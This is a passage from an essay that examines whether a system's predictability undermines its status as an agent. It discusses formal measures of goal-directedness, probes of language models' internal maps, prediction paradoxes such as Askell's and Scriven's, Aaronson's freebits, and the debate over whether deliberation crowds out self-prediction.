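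The formula gives the objection some support in one case, when the observer already knows the program. She considers only one device description, and it gives the observed actions a probability of 1. M_g cannot be more than 1, so the probability that the system is an agent cannot be more than 1/(1 + 1), or one half. An engineer who knew all of AlphaGo's weights could never think it more likely to be an agent than a device, while a Go player who watched the same games might be almost certain that it was an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this variation, calling the probability subjective and saying that it reflects the observer's background knowledge.

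A defender of goals can reply that the engineer was given AlphaGo's weights without any penalty for their length. If she must assign probabilities to descriptions before she learns anything about the system, and longer descriptions get lower probabilities, then a description that includes the weights starts with a very low probability, even if someone learns them later. This reply works only up to a point, because a program that takes any goal and calculates the best action is itself a device. The shortest description of a system as a device is therefore longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions for the computing time they need, which weakens this equivalence.

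The method reveals little about whether the mouse is an agent. Suppose there are no errors and the observer gives equal weight to four device rules: always left, always right, towards the cheese and away from it. Once the cheese has appeared on both sides, only one rule fits the mouse that goes to the cheese, so M_d is 0.25. If getting cheese is the only goal the observer considers, M_g is 1 and the probability of an agent is 1/1.25, or 80%. But if she also considers avoiding the cheese, being on the left and being on the right, each goal matches exactly one of the four rules. M_g is then also 0.25, and the probability stays at 50% however long she watches. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make the same objection more generally in *Discovering Agents*: when a system has only a few possible behaviours, their descriptions are already so short that a goal cannot shorten them.

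### Scoring the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with pure chance instead of with a rival description. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To calculate it, you first choose a goal, for example a payoff of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The goal does not tell you how competent the mouse is, so you consider every level of competence. For each level you use the most random behaviour that achieves it, which keeps your assumptions to a minimum. When there is only one decision, this behaviour has a simple form:

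p(move) = exp(β × payoff of the move) / Σ exp(β × payoff of each possible move)

This is the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, with β in place of 1/T. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β rises it makes the better move more reliably. A negative β describes a mouse that avoids the cheese. You then choose the β that best predicts the real mouse and compare the result with guessing:

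MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p(move) − ln(1 / number of possible moves)]

For a series of decisions, you add up the terms. The score is never below 0, since β = 0 does as well as guessing. It is never above the logarithm of the number of possible moves, summed over the decisions, since no probability is above 1. With one choice between two moves, the maximum is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, or one bit.

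If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model gives that move a probability of 1, and the score is ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model does so too, which requires β = ln 2. The score is then:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

The mouse that always goes left, which is not one of the examples in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, scores 0 when the goal is cheese. A model based on the cheese gives some probability p to a step towards it, whichever side it is on. The cheese is on the left half the time, so the model gives the mouse's actual move a probability of p in half the trials and 1 − p in the other half. The average log probability, 0.5 × ln p + 0.5 × ln(1 − p), is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals ln 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss. Setting p = 0.8, as if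 the mouse were fairly keen on cheese, would give worse predictions than a coin toss. But if the payoff is +1 for the left and −1 for the right, a model with a large β predicts every step and the mouse scores 0.69.

| Mouse | Moves that an informed observer predicts correctly | MEG for cheese | MEG for being on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 | 0 |
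| Always avoids the cheese | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |

So two equally predictable mice get the highest and the lowest possible score for cheese, which shows that a predictable mouse doesn't necessarily lack a particular goal. In fact, the highest score requires predictability. No model can predict a mouse better than one that uses the mouse's true probabilities, and for the 80% mouse even that model averages −0.50. This mouse therefore cannot score more than 0.19 for any goal. Only a mouse that is completely predictable to someone who sees what it sees can reach 0.69.

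MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. Its score for the goal that best fitted its behaviour fell from 26.1 when 10% of its moves were random to 2.9 when half were, and to about 0.1 when 90% were. In another test, they made the task easier by counting four squares as the goal instead of one. The score for an agent that played perfectly fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger target is easier to reach without trying.

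The score also does not depend on how much the observer knows. It compares predictions with random guessing, so an engineer who has read the mouse's program calculates the same 0.69 as anyone else. But someone who thinks goals add nothing to an explanation of behavior can point out that the rule "step to the side where the cheese is" predicts the mouse just as well as its supposed desire for cheese. MEG does not settle that dispute, because random guessing is its only baseline.

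A high score for some goal is also easy to get. MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy scores the maximum if the goals can be about the system's own actions. A language model that always picked its top-scoring token would get the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the text it produces, so the score would be uninformative. They therefore measure goals in terms of outcomes, such as where the cheese ends up, rather than actions. The score may then be too low, because a system may pursue an outcome that nobody thought to include. They also point out that the mouse that avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that seeks it. One could give the avoiding mouse's score a minus sign, but both mice are reacting to the cheese, unlike the mouse that always goes left.

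### What if the same actions had different effects?

MEG cannot distinguish between a mouse that always goes left because it wants to be on the left and one that just has a habit of stepping that way, because both behave the same in the corridor.

Kenton and colleagues propose a definition of agency that can distinguish a goal from a habit. On their account, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose an experimenter rigs the floor so that stepping left carries a mouse to the right, and lets the mouse learn this. A mouse that wants to be on the left will start stepping right, while a mouse with a habit of stepping left will keep doing so and end up on the right. A mouse that wants cheese will learn to step away from it, while one that just turns towards the smell will keep missing it.

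Their own mouse has the same problem in a milder form. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it sets off to the right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice worsens and the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, that probability falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so a mouse that knows about the ice should set off to the left instead. A simple program that did these sums would pass the test, whereas a mouse that moved at random would fail. We could predict the program's move in both conditions with certainty.

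The test also distinguishes goals from accidents. Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Under the test, stopping the water is not the rock's goal, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. A measure based only on what the rock actually does might lead us to attribute that goal to it.

A thermostat on its own also fails the test. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But the designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. After training, a frozen policy generally will not adapt to a change in what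 its actions do. But if the developers retrained it in the changed environment, they would get a different policy, so the training process passes the test.

The policy fails because it is inflexible, not because it is predictable, so its failure doesn't support the objection, even though companies usually deploy AI systems with frozen weights. With the same data, the same seed and suitable hardware, developers could repeat the whole training process and foresee its result, and the process would still pass.

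It is also unclear whether a language model fails this test. Its weights are frozen, but if its input includes a notice that two commands have swapped effects, a capable model will switch to the other command. Whether this counts as adapting its policy or applying a fixed policy to a new input depends on how we model the situation. MacDermott and colleagues criticise Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* on this point, although MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers. The method in *Discovering Agents* requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, meaning that they fix how other variables depend on one another. For the same mouse in the same corridor, the method finds an agent if we label the position of the cheese as part of a mechanism, but finds none if we treat the position as something the mouse observes.

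Even with this weakness, the test can show something that watching a system would not. Other researchers had proposed a content recommender that was meant to be safer. It would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that it had no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues asked what would happen if people reacted differently to recommendations. If the developers had trained the user model on past clicks, as is common, the predicted clicks would change and so would the recommender's policy. They concluded that such a system could still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

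### Can such a measurement be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they use the mouse to explain why. If the grid contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, and a mouse looking for cheese behaves just like one wandering about. They concede that MEG is 0 in this case, but point out that no behaviour could score higher. This does little to undermine the measure. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect, and they acknowledge that a low score may only mean a lack of evidence.

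Their argument about detail is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not still go to the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow. All of these possibilities predict the same steps in the corridor. An experimenter can separate some of them by changing the situation, for instance by swapping the cheese for bread, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* makes part of the problem precise by proving that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through an intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. A mouse that wants to eat will therefore score at least as high for reaching the right square as for eating.

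Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each of which has to guess what the other will do. The amount of calculation then grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, especially for AI agents that work in teams, but goal-directedness can still have a definite value when it is hard to compute.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a more general result in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They let the observer ascribe beliefs as well as goals, so an interpretation consists of an imagined environment and a condition for success. The interpretation is acceptable if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. They show that every system has at least one acceptable interpretation, which may be trivial, and usually has many.

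They also show that an interpretation can specify a system completely, so that the system's behaviour is the only best one, exactly when the system is deterministic. *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, the companion paper by McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), contains the full proof. For any deterministic system, one can imagine an environment in which any departure from its behaviour makes success impossible, so that behaviour is the only best one. A system that sometimes acts at random is a mixture of deterministic systems. If the mixture is the best possible, each of those systems does equally well, so the mixture is not the only best behaviour. There are exceptions when memory is limited. For example, a driver who cannot remember which exits he has passed may do best by choosing at random.

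The theorem is awkward for both sides. Without such limits on memory, only fully predictable systems have behaviour that a goal and a set of beliefs can specify exactly, yet the objection holds that these are the last systems we should describe by a goal. But the goal may be worthless. We could say that the mouse that always goes left believes any step to the right will ruin its life, and nothing it does could prove us wrong. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an interpretation is rarely if ever useful, and they admit that they cannot yet use their framework to judge which interpretations are better. They still think the theorem challenges anyone who hopes to tell agents from non-agents by behaviour alone, as Orseau and colleagues do.

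Defenders of measurement can reply that the theorem depends on letting the observer attribute any beliefs to the agent. MEG does not allow this, because it uses the real corridor, where the cheese is in plain view and is on each side half the time. We can say that the mouse that always goes left strongly wants cheese only if we also say that it is badly mistaken about where the cheese is, and we would need evidence for that.

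They can also reply that a measurement can be relative without being subjective. The distance to Paris depends on where you start, but two people who start from the same place should get the same answer. Likewise, the score of 0.69 depends on asking about cheese, but everyone who asks about cheese gets that score. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) overlooks this possibility when it rejects the frame-dependent view of Abel and colleagues because that view would make agency a property of perspective and not of the system. The paper proposes instead to sort systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, and to reserve genuine agency for the highest class. That might help exclude rocks, but it would not tell us what a system in the highest class is trying to do.

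The two camps disagree less than the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard say they do not regard the measures as fundamentally misguided, and they ask researchers to be open about their assumptions and to use the measures only where those assumptions hold. They reject the idea that a score reveals a goal inside the system. Researchers do seem unable to give a single number for "how agentic" a system is without specifying a goal or set of outcomes.

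### Measuring language models

When behaviour fits too many combinations of goals and beliefs, a system's internal activity may provide more evidence. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, made an early attempt to use it with Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They count a policy as more goal-directed if it looks like a good way to earn rare rewards, since earning these takes foresight. As a rough equivalent, they trained some copies of the model with feedback on every token and others with feedback on a single random token in each text. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their internal activity. It still did so on a different set of mathematics problems, so the training method leaves a recognisable trace. Whether that trace is related to pursuing goals depends on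 how closely feedback on one token resembles a rare reward, and the comparison seems rather loose.

In a similar attempt, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, but a classifier that saw only the raw weights could not tell which task a network had learned. They infer that goals are not directly encoded in weights, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The result may not apply to large models, and it does not rule out finding traces of a goal in a model's activity while it runs.

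In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time to a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, with the whole grid in view. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, as one would expect if the goal square rather than some quirk of the layout was guiding the model's moves.

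Then they added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from games that keys are worth having. If they had measured only how well the goal square explained the model's moves, these detours would have looked like random errors. MacDermott and colleagues described this risk of missing a goal because it isn't on the list of goals being tested.

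Arghal and colleagues also trained a classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity, and it got around 70% of the squares right. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% on average would have been correct on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. However, some matches would occur by chance, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The real map also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed map did, at about 87% against 83%. When the researchers allowed for several likely positions of the model and the goal, the reconstructed maps predicted the moves better, but having more candidates also makes it easier to find a match.

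This approach could eventually answer the theorem of McGregor and colleagues, which covers only what an observer can see from outside. If researchers can read a system's beliefs from its internal activity, they cannot invent whatever beliefs make its behaviour look rational. So far the evidence is only correlational. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal information about the grid, its moves changed only when they altered all layers of the network at once. Altering the single layers from which they had read the map had no effect.

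## Can a system be predicted if it is told the prediction?

The observers who scored the mouse in the corridor did not share their forecasts. A person or a language model can read a forecast and react to it, and some philosophers have argued that a free agent can always make the forecast wrong this way. If they are right, step 3 of the objection from predictability fails for any agent that sees the forecast in time.

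### The prediction machine

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy, provided they don't see its forecasts. One test subject, Bob, refuses to do anything he is told he has a 50% or higher chance of doing, and does anything he is told he has a lower chance of doing. The researchers ask the machine to predict what Bob will do after he sees its answer.

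Suppose the action is pressing a button. If the machine announces 99%, Bob leaves the button alone, and if it announces 1%, he presses it. Askell traces the trouble to three assumptions:

- **Prediction:** there is a process that accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
- **Rebellion:** there is a process that, given a forecast of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- **Co-implementation:** the second process actually runs on the forecast that the first one produces.

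These cannot all be true. If Bob receives the forecast, then by Prediction he does what it says, and by Rebellion he does not.

The halting problem in computer science has the same structure. Suppose a program H could determine whether any program would eventually stop on any given input. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H outputs "it stops" and stops if H outputs "it runs forever". Either output would be wrong, so H cannot exist. Here we must reject Prediction, because anyone who could write H could also write D. In the grandfather paradox, people usually reject Rebellion instead, and say that the time traveller will fail to kill his grandfather.

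Giving up Rebellion would mean that Bob sees the forecast but cannot defy it, which is hard to believe when his choice only involves a button. Giving up Co-implementation would mean that the machine breaks down or prints nonsense whenever the researchers try the experiment. Askell therefore leans towards giving up Prediction, even for someone who knows everything about Bob and even though nothing in his decision is random. She doubts this should worry us much, because the forecasts that fail are ones that help cause the behaviour they describe.

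### Working out a secret forecast

The argument goes back to *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965), which argued for a stronger conclusion. Scriven thought that some forecasts could not be made even in secret: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." It was already well known that publishing a forecast can make it false, but a forecaster can usually avoid this by keeping the forecast secret.

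Scriven imagined a chooser who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong, has all the predictor's information, and can calculate whatever follows from it. This chooser can work out the forecast without being told. If the information implied that he would turn left, he would turn right, and the implication would be false. Scriven concluded that the information must either contain an error or imply no forecast, however much the predictor learns.

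A predictor can't succeed by making a forecast and then reversing it. Lewis and Richardson (1966) explain in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that however many times the predictor reverses the forecast, the chooser will duplicate the final version and violate it.

Their own reply is that Scriven relied on a hidden premise, that the predictor and the chooser could both have enough computing power when they face each other. For any given chooser, there could be a predictor with enough power to finish the calculation, and for any given predictor, there could be a chooser with enough power to duplicate it, but the premise doesn't follow from this. Suppose the predictor has to simulate every step of the chooser's reasoning, the chooser has to repeat the predictor's work, and each needs at least one step more than the other takes. A predictor with 1,000,001 steps beats a chooser with 1,000,000,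 and a chooser with 1,000,002 beats that predictor, but they cannot each have more steps than the other. Letting the chooser calculate for as long as he likes doesn't help Scriven, because the predictor could do the same and they might both calculate forever.

I find no gap in this reply when the forecast is kept secret, but here the researchers give Bob the forecast, so he doesn't need to calculate anything. Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that extra time and computing power don't help the predictor in that case, because Bob still receives the forecast before he acts.

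Scriven noted, however, that a chooser with n options can prove at most n − 1 predictors wrong. If two machines show Bob opposite forecasts about the button, one of them will be right.

### When a published forecast can be right

Whether an announced forecast can be correct depends on how the system responds to it. Suppose a device presses a button with a probability of 1 minus the announced probability. An announcement of 0.9 is badly wrong because the device then presses with a probability of 0.1, but an announcement of 0.5 is exactly right. Under Bob's rule, no announced forecast can be correct.

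| Announced probability | Device's probability of pressing | Bob's probability of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

Scriven missed this difference. He claimed that a chooser can falsify statistical forecasts as easily as forecasts of single choices. He argued that if the predictor concludes that the chooser will pick from a certain group of options r% of the time, the chooser can pick from it (100 − r)% of the time instead. This fails when r is 50, because 100 − r is then also 50 and the forecast is correct.

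Let f(q) be the probability that a system acts after being told it will act with probability q. The announcement is correct if f(q) = q, which makes q a fixed point of f. If f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point, because f(q) − q cannot be negative at q = 0 or positive at q = 1 and so must be zero somewhere from 0 to 1. Bob's response has no fixed point because it jumps from 1 to 0 where it would otherwise have equaled q.

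He therefore needs a perfectly sharp threshold. If he sometimes misjudged numbers close to 50%, so that his chance of pressing fell smoothly from 100% to 0% as the announced number rose from 49% to 51%, some announcement in that range would be correct. A person may well be this imprecise, but a computer program can apply the threshold exactly.

Economists proved the general result in the 1950s. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied a market in which a published price forecast changes suppliers' expectations and therefore the price. Herbert Simon studied election polls in the same year. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public forecast exists if the response to it is continuous and bounded. The theorem extends the argument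 to several quantities at once. Finding the correct forecast is harder, because the forecaster has to know the whole response, including how far people will believe the announcement. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, later found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

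Scriven objected that voters' responses may well jump at 50%, where the forecast winner changes. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote, but 5% of voters abandon her for her opponent whenever a published poll shows her winning. She gets 47% if the poll puts her above 50% and 52% otherwise, so any published figure is wrong. But if she would otherwise get 60%, the pollster could correctly announce 55%. A fixed point, which continuity guarantees, can therefore also exist when the response jumps.

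There can also be several correct predictions. If depositors believe a forecast of a bank run, they cause one, and if they believe a forecast of calm, they leave their money in the bank. Either forecast would be correct, so the forecaster partly decides what happens. Alignment researchers study the same problem in oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* models an oracle whose beliefs about an event depend on the forecast it gives, and calls a forecast a fixed point if it matches the beliefs the oracle has given that forecast.

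Someone who has a language model's weights could directly measure how it responds to forecasts of its choices, by giving different forecasts to many copies and counting how many make each choice.

### Contrary circuits and sealed envelopes

Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. A single component that inverts a signal is enough to build one. Nobody can give this box a correct forecast of its next flash, yet it has no serious claim to be an agent.

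Many agents also lack this kind of unpredictability. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List says that he dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders something else in restaurants, as his friends know. If they announced his order in advance, he would presumably still order it. *The Paradox of Predictability* (Ismael 2016) treats the ability to act against any announced prediction as a kind of freedom. That is more plausible for people than for the box, because a person can adopt a policy of defiance and drop it when it harms her interests. But then her flexibility is what matters, and an observer who kept the prediction secret might foresee when she would use it.

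The argument about Bob does not rule out a hidden forecast. The researchers could show him "99%", write "he will leave the button alone" on another sheet, and seal that sheet in an envelope until he has acted. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) suggests this test, or a cryptographic version in which the forecaster publishes an encrypted forecast and releases the key afterwards. He thinks that if the sealed forecasts were reliably right, Bob's view of himself would probably change as much as if he had known them beforehand.

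### Aaronson's case for a deeper unpredictability

Aaronson accepts that people can have free will in a universe that runs on impersonal mathematical laws, but not if someone can actually build a machine that predicts all of a person's choices and lets that person check the forecasts afterwards. If such a machine existed, he asks, "Why not admit that we now fully understand what makes this system tick?" He regards unpredictability as necessary for free will but not identical to it.

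Ordinary randomness isn't enough for him. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can calculate the probabilities precisely, and nobody calls the atom free. So his imaginary machine only has to give accurate probabilities. Alice needs Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which people have no agreed way to express in probabilities. For example, reasonable people could argue forever about the chance that humans will contact an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years, whereas almost all of them would agree on a one-half chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now.

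That might only reflect our ignorance, so Aaronson looks for a physical reason why even an ideal predictor could not do better. One candidate is the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, by which no physical process can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Measuring the state reveals only part of its information and destroys the rest. Aaronson uses the term "freebits" for any such states that go back to the beginning of the universe without passing through anything that a predictor could have measured harmlessly on the way. A freebit might affect whether a channel in a nerve cell opens, then whether the cell fires, and eventually what a person decides. Aaronson stresses that nobody knows whether this happens, and he remains sceptical of the picture himself.

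Copyable software would have no such protection. Its code and memory are ordinary bits, which someone can read without disturbing them, so anyone with a copy can work out at least the probability of each response. Aaronson remarks that even a program that could pass for human in conversation would look "crude and automaton-like" to someone who could read, trace and copy its code. This is one reason the objection from predictability might count against AI systems but not people.

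However, the reason depends on hardware. Aaronson mentions research on quantum copy-protection, which aims to build devices that do a useful job but hide the information needed to predict them. Two AI systems could in principle respond to everything in the same way, but only the one with the uncopyable part would meet his condition.

### The compatibilist reply

Compatibilists hold that free will can exist in a world governed by mechanical laws. Those who reject Aaronson's condition add that it can exist even in a system that is completely predictable. List asks whether a system's behaviour is best explained by treating it as an agent that pursues goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through its own goals and beliefs. A system can meet all three conditions and still be predictable, often because its reasons are easy to understand.

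His restaurant example doesn't settle the matter, because Aaronson is worried about a machine that predicts everything correctly. Aaronson never denied that people are fairly predictable. He once wrote a simple program that correctly guessed which of two keys a user would press next about 70% of the time.

List has a better answer for that case. A complete description of a computer's circuits may allow only one next action. A description of the system's goals, beliefs and situation leaves out most of that detail, so it may allow several. List argues that these alternatives are what matter for choice, because we use them to explain behaviour in economics, history and everyday life. Calculating the circuits' next state doesn't remove them. A critic can say that they exist only because the description omits whatever decides between them, but the same is true of the alternatives we ascribe to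 people.

List denies free will to a chess computer because we can explain its moves equally well without mentioning choice, but he would ascribe it to an AI system too complex for such an explanation to be practical. A simpler mechanical account of that system could therefore lead him to deny it free will too. Dennett made a similar concession to Churchland about beliefs and desires.

Other opponents of compatibilism worry about the causes of a choice, as in the case of Ann's train, rather than forecasts of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* calls these causes "the strings of physical necessity". Aaronson replies that determinism is an empty idea if nobody could ever use it to predict anything, since one can always claim that God has a book that records every event.

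One of Aaronson's own examples also counts against his view. He imagines a robot that uses radioactive decay to generate random numbers, and argues that replacing the decaying atoms with a pseudorandom program would not deprive it of free will. If a surgeon could replace the freebits in Alice's brain with an ordinary random source, she would still have the same values, weigh the same reasons and change her plans when someone blocked them. A predictor could then calculate the odds of each of her choices, but it is hard to see what else she would have lost.

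## Can an agent deliberate about a choice it already foresees?

Bob needed someone else to give him a forecast. An agent might also forecast its own choice, but some philosophers argue that it cannot rationally do so while it is still deciding. Their argument may not apply to predictions made by others.

### The thesis and its limits

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an agent who is still deliberating cannot rationally have option-credences, which are probabilities that it will take each of the options it is considering. Isaac Levi later coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" for this thesis. Hájek illustrates it in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* with a diner choosing between red and white wine. According to the thesis, while she is deliberating, she cannot rationally think that she has a 50% chance of ordering red, or any other chance.

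In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that the diner must regard each option as a serious possibility, so she cannot be certain that she will order the red. The strong thesis is that she should not assign the options any probabilities, although she can be certain that she will order one or the other.

Both theses concern only the diner's own forecast of the choice she is making now. Neither rules out her estimating how likely she is to order red next week, or her friend estimating how likely she is to order it tonight. So even if the strong thesis is true, an observer can predict the choice of someone who is really deliberating, and a correct prediction is no evidence that the deliberation was a sham. Anyone who uses the thesis to support the objection from predictability needs a further argument to get from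 what the diner can foresee to what her friend can foresee.

### The argument from betting

We can often measure how strongly someone believes something by the bets she will accept. If she thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, she should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Spohn argued that this method fails for her beliefs about her own acts.

Suppose the diner values the red wine at $1 more than the white, and someone offers her one of two tickets that pay out if she orders white. The first costs $8 and pays $10, and the second costs 10 cents and pays $1. If the tickets were bets on rain, the first would be worth buying only if the chance of rain were above 80%, and the second only if it were above 10%, so anyone who wanted the first would also want the second. But the diner should accept the first and refuse the second. With the first, she can order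 white and gain $2, which more than makes up for missing the red. With the second, she would gain only 90 cents, which does not. Her choices depend on the size of the gain and how much she prefers red, and no probability of ordering white could explain them both.

Levi's version goes further:

1. A person prefers option a to option b, and someone offers her a bet that pays an amount S if she chooses a.
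2. The choice is hers, so she can accept the bet and choose a. She then comes out ahead at any price below S.
3. Her fair price for the bet is therefore S, which is a betting rate of 100%.
4. If credences are betting rates, she is certain that she will choose a.
5. By the weak thesis, something she is certain she will not do is not one of her options, so b is not an option.
6. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every choice, so the principles of rational choice never have anything to rule out.

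Levi finds the last step unacceptable, so he rejects the assumption that she has credences about her options. He allows that she could have them without contradiction, but says they would be "a useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no role in deliberation.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, concludes that the argument fails. He points out that offering a bet on an event can change the event's probability. We then can't read a person's credence from her bets, but she may still have one. Hájek gives an example that doesn't involve choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake. He still had that confidence before the bet was offered, even though the bet could not have measured it.

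Rabinowicz also doubts step 2. If the person isn't sure she will go through with act a, she may not want to pay almost S for a bet that wins only if she does. Levi replies that in his scenario she fully controls both the bet and the act, so she has no such doubt. His reply seems fair as a description of the scenario, but it limits the argument to people who are sure they will carry out whatever they choose.

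Hájek's objection to step 5 matters more for agency. He argues that a person can be certain she won't do something and still be able to do it. A diner who is certain she will order the red wine is still able to order the white. Levi's conclusion follows only if an "option" is something the chooser regards as possible, but Hájek thinks the word naturally means something she is able to do. He also gives a case in which option-credences seem compulsory. If the two wines are equally good and the diner decides to toss a fair coin to choose between them, she should give each a probability of one half.

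Levi says that his argument always depended on equating credences with betting rates. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) shows why that matters. Frank Ramsey, who founded this approach in the 1920s, defined a person's credences by her choices among gambles. If she is offered a gamble on which gamble she is about to accept, the offer only adds a prize to one of her options, so her response shows what she wants, not what she expects. The thesis that she has no credence about her own choice while deliberating is therefore correct on Ramsey's definition. But someone who takes credence to be a degree of confidence, however we measure it, has no reason to accept the thesis on these grounds.

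### Are such credences useless?

Spohn's other argument does not depend on bets. A person choosing between acts needs to know what each would lead to and how much she would like the result. She then picks the act she likes best, "be its probability as it may". On this view, a theory of decision does not need option-credences and should leave them out.

White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, supports this with the example of someone who is deciding whether to get out of bed and thinks she will probably stay there. Suppose she takes this prediction as a reason to get up. The more it persuades her, the less likely she is to stay in bed, so her reason disappears as she acts on it. Nor can she sensibly take it as a reason to stay in bed, since she can make the prediction false by getting up. White accepts the argument but notes that it covers few cases. A man who expects to say something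 cruel if he phones his mother can reasonably consider that when deciding whether to phone, because the cruel remark would be a later choice.

The philosopher James Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But as Liu and Price explain, he still uses option-credences to explain how deliberation causes action. As the diner compares the wines and the red begins to look better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and when she is certain, she has decided. Becoming more confident of something because it looks attractive would normally be wishful thinking. Joyce replies that a belief about one's own decision is self-fulfilling, so any increase in confidence supplies its own evidence. He concludes that deliberation requires prediction.

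Hájek points to a similar model by Brian Skyrms, in which an agent deliberates by revising its credences about which option it will choose. The agent starts with a probability for each option, calculates which options do better than its present undecided state, raises their probabilities, and repeats this until the probabilities stop changing.

He also argues that the thesis has strange consequences. A diner who thought at noon that she had a 50% chance of ordering red wine would have to lose that credence when she opened the menu, despite having no new evidence, and form one again once she had decided. Or suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. He could have no view on how likely she is to worry, because that view would give him a credence about his own choice. If he believes that he and his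 twin always choose alike, he also could have no view on what his twin will do. An AI agent working beside an exact copy of itself would be in the same position.

### How much of the dispute is about words?

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think these gaps are less strange than they sound. While the flaps on an airport arrivals board are spinning, the board shows no arrival time. Similarly, suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, and is now pacing the garden, considering new evidence. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, since she is between opinions. Liu and Price regard deliberation as another kind of updating, in which a person revises her view of what she will do.

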